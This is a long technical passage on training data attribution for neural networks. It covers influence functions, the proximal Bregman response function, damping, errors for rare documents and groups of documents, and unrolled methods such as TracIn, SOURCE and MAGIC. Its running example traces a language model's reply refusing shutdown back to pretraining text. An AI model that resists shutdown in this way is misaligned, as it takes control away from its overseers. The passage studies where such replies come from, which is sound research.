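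A less prominent experiment in the paper's appendix says more about actual training. It keeps the ordinary training loss but adds the missing control, a second warm start on the full data, and subtracts one result from the other. On the four datasets with MLPs, the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single warm start and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. (The influence estimates in this experiment used the true Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton one.)

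Much of the mismatch with warm-start retraining therefore came from a missing control, and the scores do contain information about what would happen if training actually continued. But the networks were small, and the scores agreed with retraining clearly less well than with the PBRF.

### The test on a language model

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as their standard of accuracy. They thought leave-one-out retraining took too much computation and that their scores did not estimate its result. They first tested small MLPs on regression and image data, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each of 10 test examples, they compared the influence estimates for 500 random training examples with the PBRF, which they computed by minimising its objective until convergence.

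They then ran a similar test on the 810-million-parameter language model, averaging the correlations over five queries, including the shutdown refusal, the plan for making paperclips and the comic account of Canada's prime minister. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA in all of these tests, and both beat a plain dot product of gradients. For the language model, the dot product's top-ranked passages had no noticeable relation to the query, while EK-FAC's top-ranked passages shared words with it.

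The test supports the use of curvature in the formula, but some of the disagreement it found could come from errors in the reference PBRF rather than in the influence scores. The PBRF of a large model is the solution to a noisy optimisation problem. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with many training steps, and they say they can't be confident of solving it accurately at that size.

The choice of passages is another problem, because the conclusions about the shutdown reply rest on a handful of passages out of at least 10 million. A random sample of 500 would contain, on average, 0.05 passages from the top 0.01% of scores. A good correlation across ordinary passages doesn't show that the highest scores are accurate, and the passages with those scores are the most likely to have been moved up the ranking by errors in the estimate.

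They also didn't repeat the PBRF comparison on the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced the Hal ranking and needed a further approximation to fit in memory.

### How λ changes the question

Damping changes the sum over directions, which gives each direction's contribution to the score. If $\mu_j$ is the Gauss-Newton curvature along direction $q_j$, the score becomes

$$-\sum_j \frac{(\nabla f\cdot q_j)(\nabla L\cdot q_j)}{\mu_j+\lambda}.$$

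Damping hardly affects directions whose curvature is far above $\lambda$. The formula treats all directions whose curvature is far below $\lambda$ as if their curvature were $\lambda$, so it no longer distinguishes a fairly flat direction from a completely flat one.

Changing $\lambda$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose one document's gradient products sum to 1, all along a direction with curvature 1, and another's sum to 0.05, all along a direction with curvature 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the scores are 1.0 and 4.5, so the second document ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 0.91 and 0.45, so the first ranks higher.

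As $\lambda$ grows, the ranking approaches that of a plain dot product of gradients, as Dixon and colleagues note. The dot product corresponds to a single training step on the document, which gave Li and colleagues a ranking almost unrelated to the one from the inverse Hessian. A researcher who changes $\lambda$ therefore moves between two questions that can have very different answers.

$\lambda$ can be interpreted as a limit on training time. For a quadratic loss, $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ have a similar effect to a penalty with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. Bae and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.001 for most of their networks, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 steps at a step size of 0.1. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature, so their counterfactual in effect allows different layers to move by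 different amounts.

The choice matters most for something that only one document teaches. Take again the single logit that stores such a fact, this time with no penalty on its size, and suppose that training stopped at $p = 0.99$. Removing the document means setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$. Multiplied by $N$, the relevant part of the PBRF objective is

$$D(u,u^s) + \log p + \frac{N\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta^s)^2 .$$

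The derivative of the first two terms is $(p-0.99)+(1-p) = 0.01$ for every $\theta$. When the document is removed, the sum of these terms therefore decreases linearly as the logit decreases, and only the $\lambda$ penalty keeps the optimal logit finite.

| $N\lambda$ | Change in $\log p$ under the PBRF | Change that the score predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
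| 0.001 | −5.4 | −0.009 |

A cold start without the document leaves $p$ at 0.5, a fall of 0.68 nats in $\log p$. Under the PBRF with $N\lambda = 0.001$, $p$ falls to 0.004, which means the model has learned to predict that the fact is false. An $N\lambda$ of 0.00218 would reproduce the cold start, but nobody could find that value without retraining. In practice $N\lambda$ may be much larger than any value in the table. With a million documents and $\lambda = 0.001$, it is 1,000, and the predicted effect of removal is 0.0000001 nats. The numbers would differ in a real network, where facts share parameters, but the PBRF still wouldn't determine how much a model should forget.

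In the table, a larger $\lambda$ also makes the score match the PBRF better. Bae and colleagues found the same when they varied $\lambda$ from 0.000001 to 0.5 in an MLP. Increasing $\lambda$ reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The same $\lambda$ appears in both the estimate and the PBRF, so a high correlation between them can't show that $\lambda$ is a sensible choice. When $\lambda$ is large enough, the two agree almost perfectly because both reduce to a dot product of gradients.

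Retraining can provide an independent check. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* measured how the linear datamodeling score depends on $\lambda$ and found that it often rises to a single peak and then falls. The paper also proves, under some technical assumptions, that increasing $\lambda$ slightly from zero usually improves a closely related correlation. Some damping can therefore make a ranking agree better with retraining, even though it moves the objective further from the one that retraining minimises. The sensitivity to $\lambda$ varies. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which predicted the effect of removing groups of training examples on small MLPs, first-order scores were only somewhat unstable as $\lambda$ went from 0.005 to 0.1.

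### Does the PBRF answer a useful question?

Bae and colleagues argue that influence scores are useful even though they answer a different question from exact retraining, because most uses don't need exact retraining. In one test, they gave random labels to 10% of the training images in a small MNIST set, then ranked every image by its estimated influence on its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence scores also helped to find them.

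"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" also makes the stronger claim that influence functions are arguably more useful than leave-one-out retraining when training is unfinished, because retraining mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer. This is a convincing criticism of warm starts without a control, but it doesn't justify the PBRF in particular, because comparing with a second warm start on the full data also removes the effect of longer training.

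Someone asking how training produced the shutdown reply could fairly object that the PBRF was never meant to describe training. Bae and colleagues constructed it so that the influence formula would be its slope. A close match between influence estimates and the PBRF shows that the linear approximation and the approximate inverse work well, but it doesn't show whether the PBRF resembles what happens when a developer adds or removes a document. Barez and colleagues present the PBRF as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions, and it does avoid those needed for the slope to exist. But predicting the result of retraining still requires assuming that the PBRF and retraining agree, and in the MNIST experiments they mostly didn't.

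Grosse and colleagues accept much of this. They say they test how well their scores match the PBRF, not how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand. They expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal representations and the formation of circuits such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Forming an induction head requires several parameter matrices to change together, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian can't represent this because it treats the outputs as linear in the parameters.

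A more exact calculation of the PBRF could capture some of these joint changes, and Grosse and colleagues suggest spending more computation on it. But the PBRF would still start from a model in which the circuit already exists. The documents that helped form the circuit early in training may have little effect on the finished model, and the PBRF would then give those documents little influence. Grosse and colleagues see a similar difficulty with fine-tuning, where many parameter settings fit the data and the optimiser strongly affects which one training reaches.

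Grosse and colleagues found that influence depends on word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington", a training sentence has a substantial influence only if it mentions the office before the name. For a translation from English into Mandarin, a passage with each English sentence before its Mandarin version scored 0.116, and the same passage with the order reversed scored 0.030. They suggest that the model stores what it has already processed in lower layers and what it is about to predict in upper layers, so learning an association in one direction doesn't update the other.

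They warn that this is a result about influence functions, and that full training might still transfer knowledge between word orders through processes the scores can't measure. Other researchers later trained models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that they often failed to infer "B is A". The local analysis was a good guide to real training in this case, but it took a training experiment to establish that.

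## Large weight changes, rare documents and groups of documents

Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error, the gap between the tangent line and the true curve, was small when they deleted single examples from the training data of small networks. The error can be much larger when a document's content is rare or when many documents change weight together.

### The second-order term

Differentiating the stationarity condition a second time shows how the curve bends. Writing $\theta'$ for the slope of the response function at $\varepsilon = 0$,

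$$g(\varepsilon) \approx g(0) + g'(0)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\, g''(0)\,\varepsilon^2,$$

$$g''(0) = \theta'^\top \nabla^2 f\,\theta' - \nabla f^\top H^{-1}\big[\,2\,\nabla^2 L(z_m)\,\theta' + \nabla^3 J[\theta',\theta']\,\big].$$

The term with $\nabla^2 f$ arises because the log-probability is nonlinear in the parameters. The term with $\nabla^2 L$ comes from the curvature of the document's loss, which enters the training objective along with the loss's gradient. The last term, with the third derivatives of $J$, arises because the curvature of the training loss changes as the parameters move.

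In the two-token model with ten A documents, these terms are −9, −18 and −72, which add up to the −99 in the earlier expansion. The split depends on the choice of parameter. If the parameter is the probability $p$ instead of the logit, the bend in $\log p$ accounts for −81 and the movement of $p$ for −18. With this choice, most of the error comes from the logarithm, which bends sharply near zero. Its second derivative with respect to $p$ is $-1/p^2$, which is −100 at $p = 0.1$ and −10,000 at $p = 0.01$.

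### A token that occurs once

Suppose that A occurs only once in the 100 documents. Its score is 99, so the tangent line predicts that one more copy raises $\log p(A)$ by 0.99 nats. The probability actually goes from 1/100 to 2/101, which raises $\log p(A)$ by 0.68 nats. If the document is removed, the tangent line predicts a fall of 0.99 nats, but $p(A)$ drops to zero and $\log p(A)$ to minus infinity.

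| A documents among 100 | Tangent line, one copy added or removed | Exact effect of adding | Exact effect of removing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±0.99 | 0.68 | −∞ |
| 2 | ±0.49 | 0.40 | −0.68 |
| 10 | ±0.090 | 0.085 | −0.095 |
| 50 | ±0.0100 | 0.0099 | −0.0102 |

A larger corpus does not make the tangent line more accurate for a rare document. If A occurs $k$ times among a very large number of documents, the tangent line predicts a rise of $1/k$ from one more copy, and the exact rise is $\log(1+1/k)$. For $k = 1$ these are 1 and 0.69, whether the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. Adding one copy is a small change only if the copy's weight is small compared with the weight its content already has in the corpus.

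Adding the second-order term helps little here. When A occurs once, the term changes the prediction for one added copy from 0.99 to 0.49, which is closer to the exact effect of 0.68 but too low. For two added copies, it predicts a fall of 0.02 nats, but the exact effect is a rise of 1.08. The Taylor series of $\log(1+x)$ diverges for $x > 1$, so including more terms would make the prediction worse.

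For a model that only counts, a scaled score of $s$ corresponds to an actual gain of about $\log(1+s)$. At a score of 0.1, which few scores in Grosse and colleagues' largest model exceeded, the tangent line would overestimate the gain by about 5%. A counting model can't produce a scaled score above 1, so it is little help in judging the score of 2.570 from their smallest model, but a score that large relies on the tangent line far from the point of tangency.

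The minus infinity also results from counting. A real language model shares parameters between tokens and contexts, so it would still give the token some probability if the token's only source were missing.

### A fact with one source

In the earlier one-logit example, a single document states a fact and the model has learned it with $p = 0.99$. The document's score is 0.008, but removing it lowers $\log p$ by 0.68, so the score understates the effect of removal by a factor of about 80.

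The curvature along the logit, multiplied by $N$, is 0.0121, of which the document supplies 0.0099 and the penalty 0.0022. The influence formula divides the size of the document's gradient, 0.01, by 0.0121 and predicts that the logit falls by 0.83. But removing the document also removes its curvature. Dividing by the remaining 0.0022 gives a fall of 4.6, which returns the logit to zero, as retraining would.

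That accounts for a factor of about 5.5. The rest comes from $\log p$, whose slope at the trained parameters is 0.01. Following this slope for 4.6 units gives a fall of only 0.046 nats, while computing $\log p$ at the new logit gives the correct 0.68.

In this example, dropping the document's own curvature and then evaluating the new model would therefore recover the whole effect without retraining. Damping can prevent this, because $N\lambda$ may be so large that removing the document's 0.0099 makes little difference.

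### Why scores add and true effects do not

The estimated effect of removing a group of documents is the sum of their separate estimates, because they all use the same gradient of $f$ and the same inverse Hessian. For identical documents, adding the estimates means moving further along the same tangent line. If five of the ten A documents are removed, the summed estimate is −0.45. The exact change is −0.64, as the proportion of A documents falls from 10/100 to 5/95.

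Linear regression shows what the sum leaves out. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact effect of removing any group $S$ on the prediction for a test point $x$:

$$\Delta f = -\,x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-M_S)^{-1}\,r_S, \qquad M_S = X_S (X^\top X)^{-1} X_S^\top .$$

Here $X_S$ and $r_S$ contain the group's explanatory variables and residuals. The diagonal of $M_S$ contains each point's leverage, and the other entries measure how much the points overlap. Replacing $(I-M_S)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix gives the sum of influence scores. Keeping only the diagonal of $M_S$ gives the sum of the exact individual effects, which still leaves out the overlap.

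Suppose ten identical points each have a leverage of 0.09 and a score of 1 per removal. Removing one has an effect of 1.1. Adding up the scores predicts an effect of 10 for removing all ten, and adding up the exact individual effects predicts 11, but the actual effect is 100. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It happens because the remaining copies constrain the fit when only one is removed, and removing all ten takes away that constraint. Adding copies has diminishing returns, so ten more have an effect of 5.3 rather than the predicted 10.

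The same thing happens with facts. If two documents state the fact in the one-logit example, each has a score of 0.002. Removing either one lowers $\log p$ by about 0.004, and removing both lowers it by 0.69.

Other documents matter only in combination. Suppose one document gives the town a singer comes from, another gives the country the town is in, and the query is about the singer's country. As a crude model, let the measured quantity be $f = ab$, where training on the first document moves $a$ from 0 to 1 and training on the second moves $b$ from 0 to 1. Before training on either, the derivatives of $f$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so both scores are zero, yet adding both documents raises $f$ by 1. After training on both, the estimated effect of removing each document is −1. These estimates sum to −2, but removing either document or both lowers $f$ by only 1.

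The effects of removing documents can also cancel. Hu and colleagues construct a regression in which two points have the largest positive individual effects, but removing both has less effect than removing one of them alone. The highest-scoring documents are therefore not always the group whose removal has the largest effect.

### Right order, wrong size

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, expected the tangent-line approximation to be inaccurate for large groups and tried to make it fail. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and, for each dataset, built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups were coherent, such as points from one class, points with similar features, or points with high influence on the same test example.

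The summed scores usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, often by a large margin, except when removal lowered the test loss. For added groups, the scores reportedly tend to overestimate the effect instead. The scores still ranked the removed groups in nearly the right order, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 against retraining for every dataset and quantity measured.

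The ranking also held for naturally occurring groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the sentences agree or contradict each other, each group contained the examples written by one crowdworker. Estimated influences correlated with the effects measured by retraining at 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker had a negative estimated influence on performance, and retraining without them did improve the model.

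Influence estimates for groups are not guaranteed to track actual effects. Koh and colleagues constructed data in which a group's estimated and actual effects have opposite signs, and asked why the two agree so much better in real datasets.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives much of the answer. In logistic regression, correcting for a point's own curvature multiplies its influence by $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is leverage adjusted for the model's confidence. This factor is always at least 1, which explains the underestimation. If most points have similar factors, their scores are too small by about the same proportion and keep their order.

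When the factors differ, the scores can also rank groups in the wrong order. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained a logistic regression to separate 9,600 images of cats and dogs, using 2,048 features from a fixed network, and removed groups of images chosen in several ways. The relation between estimated and actual effects depended on how they had chosen the group, so a group with a larger estimate could have a smaller effect. The rescaled scores remained accurate.

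This matters because a corpus search compares very different kinds of text. A common phrase and the sole source of a fact may need very different correction factors, and the uncorrected ranking puts the document with the higher factor too low. In the one-logit example, the factor is 5.5.

### Corrections and what they correct

Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the rescaled scores, so their method still can't represent overlap between documents. On five datasets of images, sound and email, with 0.1% to 5% of the data removed, its predictions were much closer to the results of retraining than those of ordinary scores. The two kinds of score agreed when the penalty on the parameters was strong or there were many more examples than features. Their theory for random data requires the removed group to be much smaller than $n/\sqrt{d}$, for $n$ examples and $d$ features. Clusters of near-copies are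 far from random, so the theory is most likely to fail for them.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, account for the overlap by expanding the response function to second order. Hu and colleagues point out that for linear regression this replaces $(I-M_S)^{-1}$ with $I + M_S$. In the example with ten identical points, the expansion raises the estimate from 10 to 19, while the true effect is 100.

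The second-order correction helped most with large removals. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, it improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when half the training data was removed. For groups from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every group size. But in a network with two hidden layers, the ordinary and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither had a significant correlation with retraining.

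*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* keeps the straight-line estimate for the parameters and expands the measured quantity $f$ instead. This adds a term for every pair of documents, based on how their estimated parameter changes combine in the curvature of $f$. In the singer example, the pair term is +1, which corrects the estimate from −2 to −1. The paper tested the method on groups deliberately built from similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model. The largest model was ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. Rank correlations with retraining rose in all six combinations, by up to 0.67. Also adding the second-order response term either changed little or made the results much worse.

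These corrections fix different parts of the error. The table illustrates this with the change in $\log p$ for the small models.

| Estimate | Removing five of ten A documents | Removing the only source of a fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of scores | −0.450 | −0.008 |
| Interaction term added | −0.461 | −0.012 |
| Second-order response | −0.474 | −0.015 |
| Rescaled scores | −0.455 | −0.046 |
| Rescaled scores, $\log p$ computed at the new parameters | −0.465 | −0.683 |
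| Exact | −0.642 | −0.683 |

None of the methods in the table does well on the A documents, mainly because they all leave out the term with the third derivatives of $J$. Basu and colleagues drop this term because they assume it is small. Their experiments suggest this is roughly true for the classifiers they tested, but it isn't true for a token whose probability halves.

Another approach is to update the scores as the group grows. Hu and colleagues studied an algorithm that removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates the scores and repeats. On two tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, it found groups with larger effects than ranking the examples once did, at every group size. It can still miss a cluster of near-copies, since no single copy scores high enough to be removed first. Refitting after every removal is also infeasible for a large language model.

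Hu and colleagues also warn that a method might do well on the linear datamodeling score because it fits the score's assumption of additivity rather than because it attributes behaviour more accurately.

### Groups under the PBRF

All the comparisons so far use retraining as the reference, so they mix linearization error with the other gaps between influence scores and retraining. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Groups Don't Move as One* by using the nonlinear PBRF instead. They removed 100 random groups at each size and predicted the change in loss on 100 test images. The last column of the table shows their correction, which splits each group into two clusters and adjusts how much each cluster counts.

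| Model | Share removed | Rank correlation, summed scores | $R^2$, summed scores | $R^2$, two clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.985 |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| MLP, MNIST | 1% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| MLP, MNIST | 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.995 |
| MLP, MNIST | 30% | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.968 |
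| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.975 |

The predicted order is almost perfect throughout, and the predicted magnitudes are also good, though they become less accurate as the groups grow. This is the best evidence that linearization error alone need not make group estimates inaccurate. But a random group has a similar composition to the rest of the data, so removing it changes the model less than removing a coherent group of the same size. The damping was also fairly strong, at 0.01 for the logistic regression, 0.1 for the MLP and 0.3 for ResNet-9, and strong damping makes the PBRF easier to predict.

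Choi and colleagues also found a warning sign of larger errors that can be checked without retraining. Among groups of 1% of the data, those whose members' scores varied more tended to have larger errors. The typical rank correlation between this variation and the error was 0.87 for the logistic regression, 0.70 for the MLP and 0.53 for ResNet-9. For groups of 50% of the data, it was below 0.15 for all three models, so the sign is of little use for very large removals.

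A few members can account for much of a group's effect. In one group of 6,000 digit images, the clustering put 5,997 in one cluster and 3 in the other. Across all groups of that size, ignoring the smaller cluster lowered the typical $R^2$ from 0.995 to 0.636.

### Groups of text in language models

Experiments on selecting training data give the clearest evidence that interactions between examples matter for language models. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. Selecting the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Selecting examples one at a time, and discounting each for its overlap with those already chosen, gave 66.9. On school mathematics problems, the three results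 were 19.4, 46.8 and 52.7, in the same order.

Redundancy is a natural explanation for the improvement, since the highest-scoring examples in the paper's smaller experiments on images came from just a few classes. But the correction also penalises an example for moving the parameters a long way by itself, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to redundancy.

The number of training passages that influence an output may depend on what the query tests. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts. They ranked passages with a method related to influence functions, then took one training step on the top passages and measured how much the probability of a generated text changed. When they increased the number of passages from one to 20, the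 average change grew from 98% to 471% for the literary model but fell from 134% to 77% for the Wikipedia model. They conclude that style usually comes from many passages rather than one.

The measure is noisy, since even random literary passages changed the probability by 43% to 54%. The passages also overlap. Each has 256 tokens and a new one starts every 128, so removing one passage from the middle of a book leaves all its text in the passages on either side. This overlap alone would make many passages look dispensable when removed one at a time. Berdoz and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 100 passages at a time when they retrained.

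### Abilities that appear suddenly

All of these corrections assume that the response is a smooth curve, but in a network it may jump. For example, a model with a single parameter and training loss $(\theta^2-1)^2 + 0.01\,\theta$ has one valley near −1 and a slightly higher one near +1. Adding a document with loss $-\theta$ raises the first valley and lowers the second. At a weight of 0.02, the tangent line predicts that the best parameter moves by 0.0025, but it moves by about 2 because the second valley is now lower. Derivatives at the original minimum, of any order, would not reveal this. A training run may not make this jump, since a warm start would stay in the first valley.

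Timing can produce large effects even without a second valley. Suppose a model acquires an ability abruptly, with the log-probability of a correct answer rising steadily from −8 to −1 over 1,000 updates, and some extra documents make the rise start 100 updates earlier. Halfway through the rise, those documents increase the log-probability by 0.7 nats. Long after the rise has finished, they may have no effect, and a score computed on the final model could correctly be close to zero.

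## Document order, random seeds and the course of training

The influence formula uses only the parameters at the end of training. If two documents have the same gradient at those parameters, they get the same score, even if the model was trained on one early and the other late. To account for when a document appeared, one can replace the best parameters in the response function with the parameters that an actual training run produces.

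### Differentiating a training run

If we fix the initial parameters, the order of the documents and the learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each step), nothing random remains, and the final parameters $\theta_T$, after $T$ updates, are a function of the weight $\varepsilon$ on one document. This second response function exists even if training didn't converge or the loss has no unique minimum.

Let $J_k$ be the average loss on the batch at update $k$. Let $a_k$ be the share of the extra weight that applies at that update, which is zero if the document isn't in the batch. Gradient descent then gives

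$$\theta_{k+1}(\varepsilon) = \theta_k(\varepsilon) - \eta\big[\nabla J_k(\theta_k(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, a_k \nabla L(z_m,\theta_k(\varepsilon))\big].$$

Write $r_k$ for the slope of $\theta_k$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ and $H_k$ for the Hessian of the batch's loss. Differentiating both sides gives

$$r_{k+1} = (I-\eta H_k)\,r_k - \eta\, a_k\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k), \qquad r_0 = 0 .$$

The last term is the direct push from the document. The factor $(I-\eta H_k)$ describes what the other documents do to earlier pushes. If a push has moved the parameters by $r_k$, the gradient of the batch's loss changes by $H_k r_k$, so the next update undoes $\eta H_k r_k$ of the move. Applying the rule from the first update to the last gives

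$$r_T = -\eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} a_k\,(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k).$$

The slope of the query's log-probability is $\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top r_T$. Researchers call this calculation unrolled differentiation because it writes out every update and differentiates through all of them.

Take one parameter, with $\eta = 1$ and a constant curvature of 0.09, which is the curvature of the two-token model at its optimum. Each update leaves 91% of an earlier push. If the document's extra weight applies at all of 10 updates, the pushes add up to

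$$1 + 0.91 + 0.91^2 + \dots + 0.91^9 = \frac{1-0.91^{10}}{0.09} \approx 6.8 .$$

This response factor multiplies the document's gradient. Full re-optimisation gives a factor of $1/0.09 \approx 11.1$, the inverse Hessian in the usual formula. For an A document and the query A, the slope is therefore 5.5 after 10 updates and 9 after full re-optimisation.

If a document appears at only one update, its factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.39 after 10 more updates and 0.009 after 50.

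### One pass through the corpus

Language-model pretraining usually reads most documents only once, so a document's position in the order matters a lot. Suppose a run makes a single pass through its corpus in 50 equal batches. A document then has 50 times as much weight in its batch as in the whole corpus. Per unit of corpus weight, an extra copy has a factor of 50 in the last batch and $50 \times 0.91^{49} \approx 0.49$ in the first. The average over all 50 positions is 11.0, almost the same as the 11.1 that the influence formula assigns to every document.

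The prediction that one more copy raises the log-probability by $s$ is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where in the training order the copy goes. In this example, the position changes the increase by a factor of about 100. The difference is less extreme in real runs because developers usually lower the learning rate late in training, which weakens the effect of the last documents and slows the decay of earlier documents' effects.

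How long an effect lasts depends on the curvature. With a curvature of 0.001 instead of 0.09, 95% of a push remains after 50 updates and 37% after 1,000. Directions that many documents constrain have high curvature, so later text quickly overwrites the effect of an early example of common English. The model still predicts common English well, because the later text contains the same patterns. If only one document states a rare fact, it may push in a direction that hardly any other document constrains, and its effect can last far longer.

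Some effects grow during training. Where the loss curves downwards with a curvature of −0.01, each update multiplies an earlier change to the parameters by 1.01, and 500 updates multiply it by about 145. An early document could therefore help determine which solution the model moves towards, and the curvature at the end of training would not reveal this.

Fine-tuning adds more updates after pretraining, with a different loss. Suppose a document's factor in one direction is 11.1 at the end of pretraining. If the fine-tuning loss also has a curvature of 0.09 in that direction, 50 updates reduce the factor to 0.1. At a tenth of the learning rate, they reduce it only to 7.1. If the fine-tuning loss is flat there, the factor stays at 11.1. A small amount of fine-tuning can nearly erase a pretraining document's effect on one query and leave its effect on another unchanged.

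To trace the assistant's shutdown reply to pretraining text, one would compute the reply's gradient in the fine-tuned model, carry it back through the fine-tuning updates, and then compare it with pretraining documents. Grosse and colleagues avoided carrying gradients back through fine-tuning by computing influence scores on pretrained models. If one instead applied the ordinary influence formula to the fine-tuned assistant and combined the pretraining and fine-tuning data, one would be assuming that the assistant's parameters are optimal for both.

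### TracIn and shares of credit

The simplest approximation leaves out everything that happens after the document's own update. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced it as TracIn. For batches of $b$ documents, a document's score for the query's log-probability is

$$-\sum_{k:\,z_m\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla f(\theta_k)^\top\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k).$$

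Each term in TracIn estimates how much the document changed the query's log-probability at the moment the model trained on it. In the one-parameter example, TracIn gives a document followed by 50 updates a factor of 1, although only 0.009 of the document's original effect on the parameter remains.

This would be a serious error in a prediction of what removal does, but TracIn divides the change in the query's loss over training among the training documents. In the idealised version, with one document per update and no first-order approximation, the shares add up exactly to that change. Pruthi and colleagues argue that this is better than deletion when a corpus contains near-copies.

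The shares have the right total, but they can be hard to interpret individually because they include contributions that cancel each other. In the two-token model, training lowers $\log p(A)$ by 1.61 nats and then stops changing it. If training continues at the optimum on the full corpus with $\eta = 1$, each further update adds 0.081 nats to the total share of the A documents and subtracts 0.081 from that of the B documents. After 1,000 such updates, the A documents' share has risen by 81 nats and the B documents' share has fallen by 81, although the model has not changed.

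Practical versions of TracIn use a few checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) instead of the full run. They take little compute because each checkpoint needs gradients but no Hessian. On CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which had wrong labels, ranking the images by their TracIn score on their own loss put more than 80% of the mislabelled ones in the first fifth of the list, compared with fewer than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer, and finding outliers is a different task from predicting the effect of retraining.

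### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, keep the later updates but summarise them. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessians within each as if they came from a distribution that doesn't change. For a segment of $K$ updates and a direction with average curvature $\sigma$, the effect of the segment's own documents has the factor

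$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and effects from earlier segments shrink by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With $\eta K = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.09$ the factor is 6.6, close to the exact 6.8.

When $\sigma$ is large, this is nearly $1/\sigma$, as in the influence formula. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, it is nearly $\eta K$, because the parameters have had time to move only a limited distance along a flat direction. Damping with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, the value that corresponds to this training time, gives 5.3. Influence functions with that $\lambda$ are therefore roughly equivalent to SOURCE with a single segment.

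Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models of up to about 120 million parameters, using six checkpoints and three segments, and evaluated it mainly by the linear datamodeling score. The results below are for clothing images from FashionMNIST, and each retraining run left out half the data.

| Method | Scores from one trained model | Scores averaged over ten models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
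| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, parameters averaged within segments | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The influence functions in this comparison used a damping of only 10⁻⁸. According to SOURCE's analysis, that is far too little for a short run, so some of the gap may come from poorly chosen damping rather than the lack of checkpoints.

When training has distinct stages, SOURCE's advantage is easier to attribute to its use of the training history. In one experiment, a network trained first on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE predicted the effect of removing first-stage images better than the other methods. It also did best on networks stopped after three epochs, where influence functions did worse than TracIn.

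With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximate curvature, or about three times as much in the version that averages parameters. SOURCE estimates an average over the positions a document could have had within a segment, so it can't distinguish the first batch of a segment from the last. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer pretrains, which would make a few segments a poor summary of training.

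### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the slope of one run exactly. The method starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and works through the updates in reverse. At each update, it computes each batch document's contribution by taking the dot product of the document's gradient with the gradient carried back from the query. It then multiplies the carried gradient by the transpose of the update's derivative to move it back one step. This derivative is $(I-\eta H_k)$ for plain gradient descent, and for other optimisers it includes their internal state.

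One backward pass therefore scores every training document for one query. Storing every intermediate model would take too much memory, so the underlying algorithm, REPLAY, saves only some of them. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, explains that REPLAY reruns the updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint whenever it needs a model it didn't save.

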